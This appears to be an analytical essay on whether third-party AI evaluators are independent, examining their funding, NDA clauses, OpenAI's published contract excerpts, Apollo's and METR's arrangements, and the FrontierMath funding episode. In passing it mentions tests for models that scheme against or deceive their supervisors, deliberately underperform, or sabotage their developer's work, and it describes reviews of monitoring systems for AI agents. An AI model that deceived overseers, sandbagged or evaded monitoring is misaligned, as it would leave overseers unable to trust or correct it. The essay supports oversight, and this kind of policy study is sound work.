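# Contract terms that determine whether third-party AI evaluators are independent

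## What outside evaluators do and why their contracts matter

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Since OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, some have let outside organisations run or check part of that testing. These third-party evaluators test, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers, or deceive the people supervising it. Developers cite the results in explaining publicly why they judged a model safe to release.

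According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen because a company opts in, or because it commissions and pays for them. An agreement between the company and the evaluator therefore settles who pays, what the evaluator must keep confidential, who may see or block the report, and which version of the model the evaluator tests, for how long and with what information. Those terms affect how much the evaluator's praise or silence counts as evidence.

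### Safety frameworks and threshold determinations

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company must have in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two levels. A model reaches "High" when it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" when it opens a route that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

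OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet the Critical standard, the framework requires it to halt further development.

A threshold determination is the developer's decision about whether a model has reached one of these levels. Within OpenAI's own governance, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

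The company's model Astra is an example of how such a decision comes about. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so. A model reaches it if it can either discover and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

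Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. While working through them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI chose this evidence, decided that it satisfied vague terms such as "many" and "hardened", and then decided that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

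In that case the company reached a conclusion that was inconvenient for it. An outside check matters more when a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold, because the developer then avoids the extra safeguards and the delay, and the people who reach that conclusion answer to the developer.

The public mostly learns of these decisions from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety testing. OpenAI (2026) stated the Critical determination near the top of Astra's card. The developer writes the card and can revise it, as OpenAI did when it added a note about updated alignment tests to Astra's card on 22 September and a new appendix a week later. Outside findings often reach readers as summaries in such a card, and any fuller account from the evaluator appears separately.

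### METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and that December it took its present name as a standalone nonprofit. METR says it studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself.) For years METR mainly measured what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone would catch them. Donations fund METR, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free model access from them.

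METR also keeps a public list of its risk assessments and marks each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". In October 2026 the list had 22 entries, 19 of them partnerships. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Every listed assessment of a closed model involved its developer.

Apollo Research, which announced itself in May 2023, focuses on scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a report on joint work with Apollo, uses the word for a model pretending to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In its first year, Apollo had a contract to build deception tests for the British government's AI institute, and it looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service before launch. It began under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that lends its legal status to a project.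 In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It raised money from investors and set up a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring AI agents. To protect its mission, it reserved the third and sixth board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so Daniel Kokotajlo was the only such director. Apollo plans to offer its product first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, so it could in principle evaluate a developer that is also its customer.

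Other evaluators include Irregular, which tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks; SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of dangerous biology; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

### Four kinds of outside work

People use "evaluation" for several activities that differ in what the evaluator gets to see and in whose claim comes out at the end.

The most familiar job of an outside evaluator is running its own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach their own claim about a capability. For GPT-5, the topics included long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through its training) and, in some areas, versions with fewer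 safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, where a tester may notice a model deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also invites individual specialists to try a model and fill in structured surveys, but their scores feed into the company's own assessment rather than forming a separate finding.

An evaluator can instead review the developer's methods. OpenAI arranged this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download. OpenAI worried that a malicious user might retrain the model to make it dangerous, so it did the same retraining itself to estimate the worst case. Few organisations other than the large developers could afford to repeat that experiment. Over several weeks, OpenAI showed outside assessors its approach and results, collected their recommendations, and recorded which ones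 it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a reviewer can point out flaws in an experiment but has no measurements of its own to compare with the developer's.

An evaluator who reviews a written risk report judges its argument. For example, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) then published a critique that also covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be correct.

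An auditor with a duty to the public would owe its findings to people outside the company it examines. None of the three kinds of work above creates that duty by itself. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments as a complement to a process that internal teams carry out, for use "where appropriate". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes between the developer's own testing, testing by "second-party" contractors, and third-party evaluation. It lists scale, diversity and independence as strengths of third-party evaluation, and ties independence to a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with developers. Under that strict definition, much of what the industry calls third-party work would count as second-party.

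In an early statement about its work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It called the exercises informal pilots, or research collaborations, for three reasons. First, all the work fell under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids one side from revealing what the other defines as confidential, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Second, nobody had formally committed to using the findings when deciding whether to release the models. Third, METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released.

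That statement is now out of date. METR has since published many assessments, and by November 2026 it had publicly reviewed two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report. But METR's reasons for the statement are still a fair test of any newer arrangement, and they show that an evaluator can lack independence in more than one way.

### Independence as four freedoms

An evaluator is financially independent if its income does not depend on the developer whose model it tests. It is free to speak if it can publish an unwelcome finding without the developer's consent. It is free to decide what to test if it can choose the questions and get the model version and information needed to answer them. Its future access is protected if the developer cannot exclude it from the next evaluation because of a critical report.

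A developer can grant one of these and withhold another because each depends on a different term and places a different burden on the developer. For example, OpenAI promises that payment will never depend on an assessment's results, which exposes no secrets. But OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications, because letting outsiders publish freely might expose secrets and gives them influence over the company's reputation. Deep access to an unreleased model also brings security risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore advises the two sides to agree on access rights, information handling, evaluator independence and legal protection as separate matters before a review begins. One reason is that clear access rights make it harder for a developer to restrict access midway or to stop an evaluator from following up a worrying result.

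Future access is the hardest of the four to secure by contract. An agreement for one evaluation ordinarily does not cover the next, so a developer can choose not to invite the evaluator back without breaching it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who receives access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a guarantee that good-faith testing will not lead to such penalties.

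Greater access to a developer's systems can leave an evaluator with less freedom to publish. When METR tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, it didn't need permission to publish or risk losing an invitation from the company, but it also had no inside information. A developer that opens its internal systems to an evaluator has more to protect and will usually want more say over what the evaluator publishes.

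METR had unusual access and unusual freedom to publish when it prepared its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the arrangement still left gaps. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and had no right to approve the public report. However, they could leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, which was one reason it offered them the silent exit. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would again need willing companies.

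## Who pays the evaluator

METR did not charge the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Apollo Research normally asks developers to pay for evaluations. OpenAI, which has worked with both, offers to pay all its outside assessors, and they can decline. An evaluator that doesn't charge depends on donors rather than on income from the company it is testing.

### METR's donors and free tokens

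METR accepts no compensation for risk assessment, which includes the *Frontier Risk Report*, its reviews of developers' risk reports and its capability tests of new models. It does accept free model access from developers in the form of tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill model use. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

METR's first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, with about $17 million of that for work at METR. METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, UK AISI, individuals from the trading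 firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

METR reported in an *Updates* entry of 14 August 2026 that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about four times its share of the Audacious money. It plans to spend the new money on risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, tests of monitoring systems, and research on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

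METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. During an earlier fundraising drive, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives METR faced. Her other example was free model access, which several labs provided for general research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. METR still receives this access.

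OpenAI lists credits for using its models, alongside cash, as a form of compensation for assessors, while METR treats free tokens as separate from payment. METR's position is easy to defend for the evaluation itself, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if the developer charged for that, donors would be paying for the developer's own safety checks. Free tokens for unrelated research are closer to a gift. With $71 million in commitments, METR could presumably pay for more of its own use of public models if it wanted to remove that conflict, but it could not buy access to a model that the developer has not released.

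### Apollo's fees and its move to a for-profit company

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research explains why it charges for its work. It wants evaluation to resemble larger, well-established industries, in which the people who do the checking earn a proper fee. Apollo therefore generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, until the field reaches a state where "other mechanisms may be promising", though it doesn't name any.

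Four rules from its internal conflict-of-interest policy go with the fee:

- Apollo does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It does not accept other grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses any individual with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
- It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

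The second rule prevents a developer from paying an ordinary fee for an evaluation and then thanking Apollo with a research grant six months later. It also covers organisations that Apollo expects to evaluate, so a developer can't make the grant in advance. But the rule mentions only grants and investments, not a developer's purchases of Apollo's tools for monitoring AI agents. The recusal rule would not help much with such purchases, because it removes individuals from an evaluation, and the whole company would have the financial interest. Apollo published only some details of its policy, two months before it announced its new corporate form, so it may have an internal rule for customers who are also evaluation clients.

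Apollo started with grant funding rather than this business model. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $1,535,480 in June 2023 to get it going (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). A further $2,178,700 followed (*Apollo Research — General Support*), bringing the total to about $3.7 million. Even so, Apollo Research (2024) reported at eighteen months old that it was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

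Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, partly to address that problem of scale. It argued that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also expects frontier AI safety to become a large market, and wants to help shape that market by selling tools. The investment firm 50Y led the first funding round, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several individuals. The new company bought the intellectual property that Apollo had built up as a nonprofit, at a price set by an outside firm, so that investors did not get assets built with charitable money for free. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

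How the change affects Apollo's independence will depend largely on who its customers turn out to be. Investors generally want growth, which gives Apollo another reason to please developers that might buy its product. But if Apollo eventually sells mostly to ordinary businesses that use AI agents, as it hopes to, it will depend less on any single developer's evaluation fee.

### Why a fixed fee does not settle the matter

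OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors through direct payment, a subsidy for their use of its models, or both. Some decline, depending on their "organizational philosophy". Payment is never contingent on the results. OpenAI says it offers payment because outside assessment needs to be well funded to last.

The promise about results rules out the most direct kind of influence, which is paying an evaluator more for a reassuring answer. Apollo's first rule excludes the same arrangement from the evaluator's side, but neither covers whether the evaluator gets the next contract.

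Suppose an evaluator is deciding how strongly to word a critical finding. It will receive today's fee whatever it writes, so the fee should not affect the decision. What may affect it is the chance that the developer will hire it again. If *V* is the value to the evaluator of all its future work with that developer, then the expected cost of being critical is

(chance of renewal after a reassuring report − chance of renewal after a critical one) × *V*.

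As a hypothetical example, if the future work is worth $2 million and the chance of renewal is 90% after a reassuring report but 60% after a critical one, a critical report costs the evaluator an expected $600,000, even though the developer has kept its promise. Today's fee isn't part of this calculation, so a clause about it can't eliminate the cost.

An evaluator may worry about losing future work even if the developer makes no threats and honestly intends to rehire its critics. If the developer does drop a critic, it can usually point to some other reason, such as a tight launch schedule or a need for different expertise. An outsider would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason, and so might the people at the developer who made the choice.

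Reputation, however, gives an evaluator a reason not to soften its findings. A developer hires an outside evaluator partly because the public will believe it, and an evaluator caught softening its findings would lose much of its value to developers. This probably deters outright false statements. It is a weaker restraint on judgement calls, such as which worrying result to follow up or whether to call the evidence "limited" or "inadequate", because outsiders rarely see enough of the underlying material to notice a slightly generous choice.

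The number of clients also matters. An accountancy firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one. In December 2024, Apollo named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as its partners among frontier developers and said it was beginning work with Amazon and Microsoft. With so few possible buyers, each accounts for a large share of an evaluator's future income. An evaluator could reduce that share by signing for several years at a fixed price, or a common fund could pay the evaluator, with someone other than the developer choosing who gets the work.

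### What an unpaid evaluator still needs

METR has taken fees out of the calculation, but the formula still applies, with *V* as the value of future access. All 19 partnerships on METR's October 2026 list of risk assessments involved OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Google and Meta took part in only one, the *Frontier Risk Report*, so without OpenAI and Anthropic, METR would have had at most one partnership to list.

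In a note to the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR explained that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected more than its decision to offer them a silent exit. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging the companies' redactions and tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment.

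The last of these could be ordinary editorial care, since a good report omits weak and marginal claims about anyone. But METR lists it among the effects of needing the companies' goodwill, which suggests that a flattering claim of the same quality might have been kept. METR's note does not imply that it changed the overall assessment of risk. No company paid METR for the work, yet these are the effects one would expect from a paid evaluator worried about renewal. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

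Donors can also put pressure on an evaluator. METR's *Why donate?* argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy, and a wide range does mean that no single donor can easily dictate a result. But many donors to such organisations give because they are worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, for example, made its grants to Apollo under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. An evaluator that kept reporting that everything was fine might find it harder to raise money, which would give it a reason to lean towards alarm. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and the pressure would at least push in the opposite direction from a developer's money.

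Donations may also be too small to pay for enough people. Barnes argued that METR has to understand increasingly complicated safety arguments, so it must hire researchers who might otherwise work at frontier labs, where pay keeps rising. She said recruitment was METR's main constraint and that fundraising limited recruitment. The $71 million must have eased the fundraising limit considerably, but Apollo's experience in 2024 suggests that some evaluators could not raise such sums.

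Refusing fees seems to have some value. It removes one reason to please the developer and lets an evaluator leave a badly designed engagement without losing the money for its salaries. But given METR's own account, the fee was probably never the larger part of the problem, because a developer that decides who gets access has influence over an evaluator whether or not it pays.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

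Pollution auditing provides experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own evaluators. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each industrial plant hired a private auditor to measure its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants and left it alone for others.

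The experiment covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to a summary by 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers put 233 of them under a new system and kept the rest as a control group, which went on choosing and paying auditors as before. The new system changed several things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around.
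- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies went back to a random selection of plants to check the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically above it. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely described as compliant fell sharply. The plants then reduced their pollution, even though the legal limits had not changed. They seem to have done so because they could no longer count on auditors to understate their emissions.

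The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of central payment, because the plants in the new system got all the changes as a package. No group had central payment while still choosing its own auditor, or random assignment without back-checks. The back-checks may account for most of the effect, since an auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has good reason to be honest whoever pays. Or random assignment may, because a plant that can't choose its auditor can't reward a lenient one with more business. The bonus arrived a year later than the rest, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect either, because by the second year the auditors had also had time to learn that the back-checks were real.

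METR's arrangement changes only one element of this package. Its money does not come from the developers, but they still decide whether to invite it, and no independent agency routinely repeats its tests on the same unreleased model. The Gujarat trial does not show which element made auditors honest. METR's policy captures most of the benefit if it was central payment, but rather little if it was random assignment or the back-checks.

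AI evaluation also differs from pollution measurement in ways that would make the package harder to copy. Someone can return to a smokestack and take a second reading in the same units. AI evaluators must judge from many imperfect tests whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and two competent evaluators may honestly disagree. A bonus for accuracy would need an agreed right answer. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign at random, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming. The trial is therefore strong evidence that auditors who depend on the companies they audit can produce false reports on a large scale, and that changing incentives can help, but it is much weaker evidence about which change AI evaluators need most.

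### FrontierMath and undisclosed funding

An undisclosed payment can also mislead people. That happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2%. On the same day, a new version of the benchmark's paper included an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

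The funding became controversial in January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that people who had worked on the benchmark did not know of the connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians were involved. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and many apparently assumed that Epoch would keep the problems from AI companies too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to disclose the funding until the day it unveiled o3.

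Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models on the commissioned problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

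Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly reveal the company's involvement. It asked ahead of the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch admits that it should have done so more systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, had described stricter terms in a reply to the LessWrong post, writing that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing both the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to much of the data. The two accounts are fairly consistent on the funding. Epoch could tell contributors that a lab was paying but could not name it, and Besiroglu said that some of them had been told this. The accounts are less consistent on data access. Epoch's statement mentions a restriction on revealing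 OpenAI's involvement. It also says that Epoch did not explain the access and ownership terms when it announced the partnership in December, but gives no contractual reason for that further delay.

The access mattered because people used the benchmark to judge OpenAI's progress. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters wanted the agreement in writing, though one contributing mathematician doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI complied. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing successive versions of a model on them and keeping the changes that raised the score.

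The separate set of 50 problems was meant to guard against this, but it wasn't ready for the o3 announcement, and Epoch was still finalising it when it published its clarification. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at the time that he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and held most of the answers, had therefore announced a striking result on an apparently independent benchmark before Epoch could confirm it. This shows how a sponsor's control over the timing of disclosure can keep readers from judging a result properly when it gets the most attention. It doesn't show that the score was wrong, or that Epoch changed anything to suit OpenAI.

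FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and OpenAI did not use it in this case to declare a model safe. The funding problem would be at least as bad for a test of dangerous capabilities. A developer with early access to such a test could learn which questions its model would face, and the public might take a low score as evidence that the model is below a danger threshold.

Epoch has since changed its disclosure practice while continuing to work for developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, the largest being $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists collaborations and consultations, but may leave out those worth less than $30,000. In 2026 these included an audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI and a test of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on the benchmark. Epoch aims to charge at least what industry consultants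 charge, to avoid subsidising its partners. When choosing projects, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It has also committed to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

An evaluator can make such a commitment only if its contracts allow it. OpenAI's published sample terms for pre-deployment assessments define confidential information to include the terms of the agreement itself. An assessor bound by that definition may not reveal how much it was paid unless OpenAI consents or discloses the terms first.

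## What the nondisclosure clauses cover

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One covers research publications, one defines confidential information, and one lists exceptions to secrecy. They appear to be the only contract wording of this kind that a frontier developer has made public.

OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", and they leave out surrounding text and important definitions. They may also come from different agreements, since the evaluator is the "Supplier" in the publication and definition clauses but the "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in the exceptions clause. OpenAI does vary its terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised it for giving four assessors very different amounts of time and access. The excerpts therefore show what kinds of restriction OpenAI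 has used, but not which evaluator accepted which restriction.

### The publication clause

The publication clause lets an evaluator use its "Work Product" for research, academic publication, science and education. The excerpt doesn't define the term, but it presumably means whatever the evaluator makes or finds, such as test results and a report. The evaluator either keeps this right or receives it from OpenAI under a licence, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns the results.

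The evaluator's use must be noncommercial, and the evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI for written approval before publishing or disclosing it, even if it contains nothing confidential. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusal, though the full contract may. Without a deadline, OpenAI could block a report by not replying.

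Under this clause, confidential information includes "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work product that the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. This helps the evaluator, because a model that it tests in April and OpenAI releases in May counts as public for a report it proposes to publish in June.

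But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", so an early checkpoint stays non-public after OpenAI releases the finished model. A version without refusals, which OpenAI would not ordinarily release, also stays non-public. A model available only to selected customers would probably count as non-public too.

The most informative tests often use such versions, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it declines to answer questions about them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. Under the publication clause, results from the railfree version would stay confidential after launch.

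### The definition of confidential information

The definition clause is broader. It covers almost anything the evaluator learns through the job about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's work product, whichever model that work concerns. A table of results from the evaluator's own tests gets the same protection as a document OpenAI handed over.

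The evaluator must keep all this information strictly confidential and may use it only to perform its services for OpenAI. The limit on use could matter even when the evaluator reveals nothing. An evaluator that privately learned of a weakness in a model might hesitate to build a public test around that weakness, because OpenAI could argue that the test used confidential information.

Information stops being confidential if it becomes public through no fault of the evaluator. The clauses also exempt information that the evaluator can show it already had, and information it rightfully receives from someone else without restriction. So when OpenAI summarises a finding in a system card, the evaluator may repeat the summary, but the rest of the evaluator's results stay confidential.

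"Supplier", "Services" and "Work Product" are common terms in consulting contracts, where a client pays for analysis for its own use and expects to control it. OpenAI may have adapted such a contract without thinking much about critical findings, but the terms have the same effect on those findings whatever its intent.

### The exceptions clause

Under the exceptions clause, the duty of secrecy ends two years after the information is disclosed, unless the information is a trade secret, in which case the duty lasts as long as the trade secret does. In US law, a trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method could easily qualify. The bare conclusion that a model can help someone make a biological weapon less clearly qualifies, but an evaluator that published it would risk a lawsuit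 over whether it does. It's also unclear when the two years begin for a result that the evaluator produced itself, since OpenAI never disclosed it to the evaluator.

The clause also allows a researcher to publish noncommercial work without approval if the information comes from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Publishing information from any other version requires OpenAI's written approval. The publication clause, by contrast, requires OpenAI's approval for any publication of the work product, including results from a model that anyone can use.

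OpenAI's description of its practice is closer to the exceptions clause. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers about their testing. OpenAI answered that evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests independently on the deployed model, but that results from the pre-deployment period fall under the NDA and require prior approval. It had given the Future of Life Institute (2025) much the same answer a year earlier.

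An evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and obtain confidential treatment, and it must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception presumably covers responding to a subpoena, but probably not answering a regulator's informal request or volunteering a warning to a regulator, which aren't required. Whistleblower laws might still protect some warnings, but the excerpts contain no such protection.

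The remaining exceptions are standard commercial wording and closely match those in OpenAI's *Business terms* for ordinary customers. They cover information that is already public, previously known, lawfully received from others or independently developed. The passages about models and their versions are specific to this kind of testing, and they matter most when an evaluator disagrees with the developer.

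### A finding that contradicts the developer

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model for a developer that uses OpenAI's wording. In March, it tests an early checkpoint. In April, it tests the launch candidate, both as the public will receive it and in a version without refusals. It concludes that the model reaches the High level because it would make producing a biological weapon significantly easier. The developer decides the model is below High and releases it in May.

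Before the release, the evaluator can't publish its conclusion without written approval, because the conclusion is work product and concerns a non-public model. Even a vague public warning about an upcoming model would reveal something the evaluator learned on the job. The evaluator can argue its case to the developer's staff, but the excerpts don't entitle it to a hearing before senior leadership or the board.

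In June 2026, METR wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, a conclusion that suited OpenAI. METR relied partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it. It acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material. If METR had concluded from similar evidence that the model did reach Critical, OpenAI could have kept that conclusion from the public.

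If the evaluator signed the publication clause, it still needs approval to publish its April results after the release in May. If it signed the exceptions clause, it can apparently publish the April results from the version that is now generally available, because the wording depends on which version was tested, not when. OpenAI's survey answer allows less, since it places all results from the pre-deployment period under the NDA. A cautious evaluator would avoid a dispute by repeating its tests on the released model.

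But it would lose much of its evidence by doing so, because the released model will refuse many questions about biology. The results from the version without refusals remain confidential, and ordinary users often can't see the chain of thought. A developer's terms of service can also hinder testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* argues that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. Even if the evaluator overcame these obstacles, the public would hear its warning only once the model was in use.

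The March results are even harder to publish because the early checkpoint is still a non-public version, and the exceptions clause explicitly excludes such versions from its permission to publish. The evaluator might be free to publish two years later if the result were not a trade secret, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The other two excerpts have no expiry date. If the unfinished model already had a dangerous ability, readers would want to know why the developer thought the finished one lacked it, though the developer could fairly reply that a checkpoint is not the product it released.

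The excerpts don't mention whether the evaluator may reveal that the developer refused permission. A refusal is probably confidential, because the definition clause covers information about the developer's business that the evaluator learned through its work. The contract terms that allow the refusal are confidential too. OpenAI has now published some of those terms, so anyone may quote them, but an evaluator might still breach its contract by confirming that it signed them.

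METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval. Readers saw that notice only because OpenAI approved the post. If OpenAI had refused, outsiders might have assumed that METR had not evaluated the model, which can happen for ordinary reasons. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because of limited capacity and other priorities.

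OpenAI has since agreed to different terms with some evaluators. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By November, Apollo had obtained terms that let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes those terms, which allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce, another evaluator that signed with OpenAI that month, still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

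### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these four companies appears to have published comparable contract text. They have mostly described their terms in surveys and announcements, which can leave out the definition or exception that would decide a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but does not identify the developer.

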